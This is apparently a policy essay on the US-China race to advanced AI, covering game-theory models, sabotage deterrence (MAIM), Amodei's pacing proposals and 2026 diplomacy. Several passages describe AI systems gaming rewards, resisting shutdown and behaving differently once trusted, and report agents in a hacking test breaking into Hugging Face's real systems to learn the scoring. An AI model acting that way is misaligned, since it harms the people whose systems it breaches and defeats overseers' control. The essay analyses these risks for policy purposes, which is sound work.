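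They also consider what countries earn from less advanced AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier if a careful pace earns more than a rushed one. This seems doubtful while AI companies make money by releasing better models sooner, though a serious accident could change that.

### When two racers are more dangerous than one

In RAND's model, c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if a second country joining the race made catastrophe more likely. The following illustration, which is not RAND's, shows how much it would change.

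Two countries each choose to race or hold back. A country that races alone wins and gets 100, while the other gets 0. If both race or both hold back, they get 50 each. A catastrophe can happen only if somebody races, and it leaves both countries with −100 instead. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a lone racer expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, and the country that held back expects −10.

| Chance of catastrophe if one races / if both race | Both hold back | One races (racer / other) | Both race | Game |
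|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 30% | 50 each | 80 / −10 | 5 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% / 50% | 50 each | 80 / −10 | −25 each | Chicken |
| 30% / 30% | 50 each | 40 / −30 | 5 each | Stag hunt |

With risks of 10% and 30%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of −10 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 5, when they could have had 50 by both holding back. Trust doesn't solve this problem, because a government that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing. An agreement would need some penalty for breaking it.

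With risks of 10% and 50%, a country prefers to hold back if the other races, since −10 is better than −25. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Racing is the better choice only if a government thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back. Each side then has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what, for example by announcing a national project that would be embarrassing to cancel. If both do this, they get the worst outcome in the table.

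With a 30% risk in either case, racing against a country that holds back brings only 40, less than the 50 from mutual restraint. This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to go after hares alone. Restraint is stable if each side trusts the other, but a government would have to be at least 78% confident that its rival was holding back.

Abraham and colleagues consider the game of chicken unrealistic for AGI because their model uses a fixed cost. Chicken looks more plausible if two hurried programmes are much more dangerous than one. Nobody can measure these probabilities of catastrophe, and governments that disagree about them will also disagree about which game they are playing. In the illustration, racing alone stops being attractive once its risk of catastrophe exceeds 25%. Evidence about the danger of AI could therefore change what governments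 want to do, even if it didn't make them trust each other more.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has also tested how people respond to a similar situation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support. The participants discuss the options with a facilitator playing the national security adviser and recommend a course of action to the president.

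Participants who believed that AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider helping American developers in ways that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow China down. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

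This is roughly what RAND's model would predict, with a large A − B leading to acceleration and a large c to restraint. But the model gives both governments the same estimates, while people on the same side of the exercise disagreed after hearing the same briefing. Many of their disagreements were about facts. They had to judge whether China could meet its deadline and whether the company's system really was AGI. They also wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

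Predd and colleagues also report debates over what was holding AI companies back. Participants often favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving labs access to classified data. These proposals are practical, but the exercise makes them look more attractive than they might be in reality, because its scenario assumes a Chinese crash programme. Real officials would first have to establish that one existed.

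### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival that can't win a race could try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage any project that seems likely to give another state superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which would follow an attack, sabotage under MAIM would come before the rival's project succeeds.

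Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly drastic steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Hackers or recruited insiders secretly tamper with the model's weights or training data, so that training produces a disappointing model.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or power supply of data centres.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

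States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which also considers sabotage a possible default, cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. These are imperfect precedents for the United States and China. Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and Germany was already at war with the countries that sabotaged it. Sabotage can also fail, as North Korea got its weapons anyway.

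MAIM is partly a prediction that states will attack threatening projects whether or not anyone approves, and partly a policy for making this less chaotic. Under the policy, states would discuss in advance which projects would provoke an attack and which steps would come first. They would also let rivals inspect data centres, and build them away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics who reject the prediction, the policy or both.

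### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND argue that even a believable threat of sabotage may not deter a state, because if a rival destroys its project, it loses the same thing it would have lost by giving the project up, so it might as well try. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence, similarly doubts that sabotage would do enough damage to stop a determined state.

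Their argument assumes that a state gets little by holding back. In the illustration with risks of 10% and 30%, racing alone is worth 80 and mutual restraint is worth 50. If successful sabotage leaves the racer with 0, racing stops being worthwhile when sabotage has more than a 37.5% chance of succeeding. But if restraint were worth only 10, that chance would have to exceed 87.5%. A threat therefore works much better alongside an offer, such as a share in the benefits of AI. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, includes such rewards among the ways a state can keep others from attacking its AI programme, along with protecting the programme and threatening to retaliate.

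Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't stop. The threat forces the state to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and the state may choose less provocative methods. If it protects its data centres heavily and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn what it intends. These effects would slow a race, which falls short of deterring one, and a state that expects an attack may decide to hurry.

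### Seeing a project in time

A government can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about, and sabotaging a harmless one is dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments are likely both to miss real threats and to mistake harmless projects for threats. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are hard to detect by satellite. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

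False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 40 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence. The agency has a 90% chance of recognising it and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and about two false ones, so roughly two-thirds of its alarms will be wrong. That error rate might be acceptable if the response is more spying, but it is far too high to justify bombing a data centre.

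Arnold adds that progress may come too fast for inspections, and that many scattered laboratories are hard to watch at once. Espionage could also raise tensions, because a spy who can tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably steal some of its methods too. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to pretend it is further behind than it is. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Telling them apart would require intrusive monitoring of a country's military and economic secrets.

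Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous. Frightened states would attack on bad information even without MAIM, they argue, and MAIM at least encourages them to accept inspections. This is a fair defence of the proposals, but it doesn't show that they would produce a stable peace. The inspections would also have to be working before states began to suspect each other of being close to superintelligence.

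### Choosing the threshold for an attack

Hendrycks and Khoja name the clear line that some critics say MAIM lacks. A state must not begin an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves. This is how an intelligence explosion would start.

They also argue that a threat can be somewhat vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no state has tested the threshold. They think "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, but governments could start with a rough one and clarify it through talks. If talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

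Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years by most projections, and that governments could agree on an earlier threshold if it proved faster.

Gradual automation is a harder problem for them. AI already does some of the work in American laboratories, and a company could raise its share from half to 90% to 99% with no single day when recursion began. Outsiders would struggle to tell 90% from 99%, although almost all of the danger might lie between them. A threshold based on something inspectors could measure, such as how many chips are running AI research without human supervision, would be easier to enforce, but it would require access that no American or Chinese company gives a foreign government today.

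### Data centres and retaliation

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that advanced AI is easy to sabotage. Its data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the data centres, laboratories and chip supply would take a lot of time and money away from research.

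But stopping a programme is harder than hitting a data centre, because a company can keep copies of a model's weights at other sites and its researchers would still know how they had built it. An attacker would probably have to damage many data centres, or keep damaging them. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could do this. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that states avoid protective measures that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This partly conflicts with American efforts to secure laboratories against foreign spies, though a company can isolate the network that holds its weights while leaving its power lines and cooling towers exposed.

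If cyberattacks stop working, only physical attacks are left, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that MAIM would then become unstable. The two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless activity in a data centre. They also think many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They accept that a country might risk war if a rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion, as the United States did over missiles in Cuba.

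In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, such as assured retaliation and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because a state whose model keeps failing in training has lost its project even if it never finds out who was responsible.

That answers the objection about deterring the racer, but the saboteur also has to consider how the racer might retaliate. Secrecy helps the saboteur because a state can't retaliate until it knows whom to blame, but it also creates a risk that the racer will blame the wrong country. Russia has as much reason as China to fear an American superintelligence, and the United States might mistake a Russian attack, or an ordinary software fault, for a Chinese one.

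Critics and defenders of deterrence by sabotage also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say those words describe the bid for superintelligence, and that sabotage is self-defence. In a real crisis, each state would probably see the other as the aggressor.

MAIM seems more convincing as a warning than as a way to keep the peace. A state that openly tries to dominate the world through AI should expect spying and cyberattacks, which lowers the value of racing. Keeping the conflict from going beyond cyberattacks would depend on good intelligence and calm leaders, both of which would be scarce at that point.

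### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that an American race to AGI would carry three great dangers: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, and humanity could lose control of what the winner builds.

A race has at most one winner, which may not be the country that started it. If American policy led Beijing to concentrate its chips and researchers on one project, the United States would face a more dangerous competitor than it does today.

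This is an example of the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. They respond in kind, and everyone ends up less secure even though nobody wanted a conflict. The dilemma is worst when states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Rivals can recognise a fleet of bombers as weapons, but they may not be able to tell whether a new data centre will be used to serve hospitals or to design weapons.

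AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. One of them might not know that its rival had already hacked its systems. Mueller adds that a state might strike first if it feared losing its nuclear deterrent, even if that fear were mistaken.

Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer than a slow one. She thinks much of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI, and that getting through it quickly would give governments a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competition makes companies and governments neglect safety. Kreps may be right about uncertainty, but her argument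 depends on the race being open, and racing states have strong reasons to keep secrets.

The danger of losing control comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system do what people intend. Developers train AI partly by rewarding good results, and a system may earn the reward in ways nobody wanted. Good behaviour in training also doesn't show why a system behaves well, so the system may act differently once people rely on it. A superintelligence could harm people without hating them, because it might want resources they need. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if it keeps running.

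Some of this behaviour has already appeared. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. The incident shows that AI agents will break rules on a large scale in pursuit of a score, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would try to take over the world.

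Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that same year and concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either that such AI was a large threat to human survival or that it was no threat.

Careful development takes longer, so racing makes the danger worse. It leaves less time and money for alignment research and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on that research. Rendall and colleagues quote the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. The lone racer in the prisoner's dilemma accepts such a risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe, because an expected 80 points is better than 50.

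The outcome may also depend on the least careful developer. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 41% chance that at least one releases such a system. A race increases both the number of developers and the chance that each makes this mistake.

Supporters of racing can reply that alignment research depends on progress in AI. Researchers learn more from studying powerful systems than from guessing about them, and advanced AI could do some of the research. *Against racing to AGI* treats this as one of the better arguments for racing. It is a good reason to study the most capable models, but a weaker reason to build new ones before researchers have finished studying those they have.

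### If only one side holds back

The most obvious objection to these warnings is that a country that holds back alone may let its rival win the race. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that country would get −10, the worst result. The world would still risk losing control of the AI, and a less careful or more authoritarian government might end up in charge of it. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But it denies that any opponent is certain to, and argues that a country's own choice affects what its opponent does.

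In the same illustration, the better choice depends on that effect. If China is 50% likely to race whatever the United States does, racing is worth 42.5 points to the United States and holding back is worth 20. If China is 90% likely to race when the United States does, but only 20% likely when it doesn't, racing is worth 12.5 and holding back is worth 38. If China is at least 75% likely to race even when the United States holds back, holding back is never the better choice.

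The evidence on Chinese policy suggests a probability well below 75% at present, which favours the critics of racing. But that probability could rise quickly as AI improves, and an American government might not find out in time. A large, public reduction in American effort would therefore be risky without an agreement between the two countries or a reliable way to see what China is doing.

A country can do a lot for safety without slowing down unilaterally. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem with rivals, since no state benefits if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing of this kind would help if a rival wants to be careful but doesn't know how, though it would do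 much less if the rival knows how and is in too much of a hurry.

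## Using a lead to slow down: Amodei's proposal and the US-China dialogue

A country that is ahead in AI can slow down to make its AI safer and still reach AGI first. Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, argues for this in *The Bitter Struggle* (2026), a book he co-wrote on superintelligence and the great powers. According to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, he wants the United States to build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first. On this view, chip controls both hold back a rival and give safety researchers more time.

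The best-known plan of this kind comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI, he writes, has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it does more of the work of building its successors. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

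Calls to pause AI go back to 2023, but Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act by themselves, so researchers could have learned little from them about dangerous AI. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models. He believes that if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment, this would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

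He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves. They would need an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
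3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It had explained in June that it wouldn't slow down alone because a pause by one company would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

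Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he holds that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei thinks those projects would ignore the risks of misaligned AI, and that if they avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore also supports chip controls, better protection against model theft and measures against distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

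### How much time a lead can buy

A leader that must not come second can delay reaching a dangerous level of AI by no more than the length of its lead. Suppose the follower is four months behind and keeps up its pace. The leader can stop for four months, work at half speed for eight, or work at two-thirds speed for a year. Each option delays the leader by four months, which uses up the whole lead. A partial slowdown gives researchers longer to study each generation of models, but it doesn't increase the total delay.

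An extra year therefore takes a 12-month lead or a slower rival. Suppose the dangerous level is *M* months away for the leader at its old pace. A follower that is *L* months behind and works at a fraction *f* of that pace will get there in (*M* + *L*) ÷ *f* months. The longest delay the leader can afford is

(*M* + *L*) ÷ *f* − *M* months.

The table assumes that the leader would otherwise reach the dangerous level in 12 months.

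| Follower's lag today | Delay if the follower keeps its pace | If it is 20% slower | If it is 50% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 12 months | 26 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 14 months | 30 months |

In this calculation, chip controls lengthen the lead by slowing the follower. Epoch estimates that Chinese models lag by seven months on average. With that lag, controls that slowed Chinese developers by a fifth would give the United States a lead of about a year, which is what Amodei hopes for. A two-year lead would require slowing them by nearly half.

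Controls take time to have this effect. If the dangerous level were only three months away, slowing China by a fifth would let the US delay for nine and a half months instead of seven before China caught up. Automating research first doesn't add time, because a rival that automates four months later can still be only four months behind in calendar time.

### Whether China would slow down as well

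China's pace probably depends on America's, but the formula treats the two as independent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy. They distil American models, copy proven techniques, and buy training data for much less once it is a few months old.

ChinaTalk relies on an estimate from the think tank IFP that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but IFP estimates that distillation closes half of it. If so, China might take closer to 13 months than seven to catch up after a complete American stop, because its developers would have no new American models to learn from. This is an upper estimate, since they could still learn from American models already released. ChinaTalk acknowledges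 that the evidence behind IFP's figure is scarce.

The same estimate suggests that cutting compute would shorten the American lead less than one might expect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds a little over three. American labs that gave up half of their compute would therefore lose about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate by itself without falling behind.

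Companies could also keep developing models at full speed but test them for longer before release. This would give China less to copy and might even widen the lead. But it wouldn't slow development inside the labs, where Amodei expects AI to start building its own successors.

### Whether a year would be enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law instead. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models. It would also set a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

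The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated what these waits would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates, all of them highly uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
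| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

A third measure, delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. All of these delays would fit within a seven-month lead, so the United States could adopt the measures without China's agreement, but the delays would fall well short of an extra year.

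Lifland thinks even a year or two wouldn't be enough. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks the United States will probably need a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under his plan, if China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they had to. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government could order a slowdown today with almost no preparation.

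Amodei replies that AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain this last belief, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows. Whether the lead is long enough depends on how long alignment research will take, which nobody knows. The United States could slow down for almost a year on its own, which would nearly be enough if the research takes a year, but no lead that anyone has measured would be enough if it takes ten.

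### Whether the leader would really slow down

A lead only improves safety if the leader is willing to give some of it up, and leaders rarely are. In 1961, American intelligence found that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, though many people had feared it was behind. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. A government that has spent years warning about falling behind will struggle to announce that it is far enough ahead to slow down.

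Companies have commercial reasons to keep going. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning this competition and preparing to go public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. After Anthropic called in June for a way to pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

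Amodei argues that Congress should make the limits compulsory. This is better than promises, particularly if Congress sets the waiting periods before a company has a breakthrough it badly wants to use. But a later Congress could repeal the limits, and the pressure to do so would be strongest if China seemed to be catching up.

### Which lead, and how it looks from Beijing

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never says what leading in AI means. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers. A better model doesn't produce drones unless somebody also supplies the minerals, builds the components and trains the troops. He also finds it odd that Amodei fears losing control of AI but assumes that China's AI would obey China.

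The lead that matters for deciding how long to slow down is the time until China could build AI that is dangerous in the way Amodei fears, such as AI that automates AI research. This is narrower than the lead Bauschard describes. Governments would still have to agree on an estimate. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If he is right, the United States could take an extra year without any help from chip controls, but it couldn't if Epoch's figure of seven months is right.

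China may also see only the attempt to get ahead, not the intention to slow down afterwards. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

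The New Indian Express column makes a related criticism, citing a game-theory paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader may want to pause while the follower sprints to overtake it. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. By the column's count, Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

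Amodei could reply that he can't rely on China changing its mind, and that chip controls work whether or not it does. He could also show China that the slowdown was real by starting it before the lead grew. Still, under his plan Beijing would accept restrictions now in return for American caution later. The plan would be more persuasive if the United States offered something at the same time, such as the safety research done in its extra months.

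### Two races at once

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, offers a way to decide what rivals should share. He distinguishes the race with China for economic and military supremacy from humanity's race to learn to control superintelligence before somebody builds it. He says America must dominate the first "without triggering disaster in the second".

Beall wants tighter export controls and faster military use of AI, but also a "grand bargain" with China and an AGI treaty. Rivals can cooperate while competing, as when the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks on its nuclear weapons. Under Beall's approach, the United States could keep its training methods secret but share what it learns about AI systems that deceive their developers or resist being switched off.

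The two races are hard to separate in practice. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably is good for safety, but it also makes the system more useful as a weapon or research assistant. Export controls may help the United States in the first race but make China less willing to cooperate in the second.

### What the two governments have agreed

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's first essay within two days, according to The New Indian Express. A day later, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". On 26 September, after Xi Jinping had visited Washington, Trump repeated his opposition to a slowdown, saying the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said he didn't want to open American AI to China, because "we're leading by a lot".

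Three days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, including for hacking and for biological and chemical threats.
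- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The third layer resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, but the accord doesn't create a shared government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. None of the layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so the accord could make development safer without slowing it.

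The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) relays China's account, in which the two sides explained their views on risks and China objected to American restrictions. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

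At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The two governments didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information they would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom.

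A communication channel could be useful even if the US and China keep racing. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese hospitals, the US would want to tell China quickly that it hadn't ordered the attack, though China would still have to decide whether to believe it.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen the following week was supposed to advance the dialogue.

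Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to China's state news agency, while Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

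The two leaders still disagreed about international rules, with Xi calling for joint safety work and Trump opposing global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told the other leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" to stifle it.

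Published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't make clear whether the dialogue has formally met. The leaders' agreement on military AI is a statement of principle, and nothing announced so far commits either country to slowing down. The leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What rivals could verify

Neither country would slow down for long without evidence that the other had done the same. Arms control has worked best on things that outsiders can see. The New Indian Express gives the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei cites the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, as a model for a limit on AI improving itself. That limit would be harder to verify, because satellites can count missile silos but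 can't tell whether a data centre is training a more powerful model or answering users' questions.

Beall also notes that AGI lacks the enrichment plants and radiation that reveal a nuclear programme. But it does need many chips and a lot of electricity, so governments could verify a limit on the total size of data centres fairly well using satellite images, power consumption and sales records. They could also verify a complete shutdown, because an idle data centre gives off little heat. Hidden sites and smuggled chips would leave some doubt.

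A slowdown that lets companies keep serving customers is much harder to check, because the chips that serve them can also train new models. To verify a 90-day waiting period, inspectors would have to know when a company finished training a model and whether its researchers had used it since. They would need access to the company's internal records, and even then they could miss work at a site they didn't know about.

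Embedded evaluators could see much of this from inside a company. But thezvi reports that the labs haven't shown them everything employees can see, partly to protect intellectual property. If American companies hesitate to show their methods to American evaluators, they will be far more reluctant to show them to Chinese inspectors, and Chinese companies have the same reason to keep Americans out.

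Inspectors can sometimes verify a limit without seeing everything. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Anthropic has mentioned as a loose model for a pause, let the United States and the Soviet Union each station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The inspectors checked what came out without learning how the plant worked. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly count the chips that went in and confirm how much power the site used. This could verify a limit on compute but not a limit on self-improvement, because inspectors couldn't tell from the gate what the chips were computing.

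The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions may be the hardest to verify. A weapon with a human operator can look identical to one without, and a software update could remove the operator's role in minutes.
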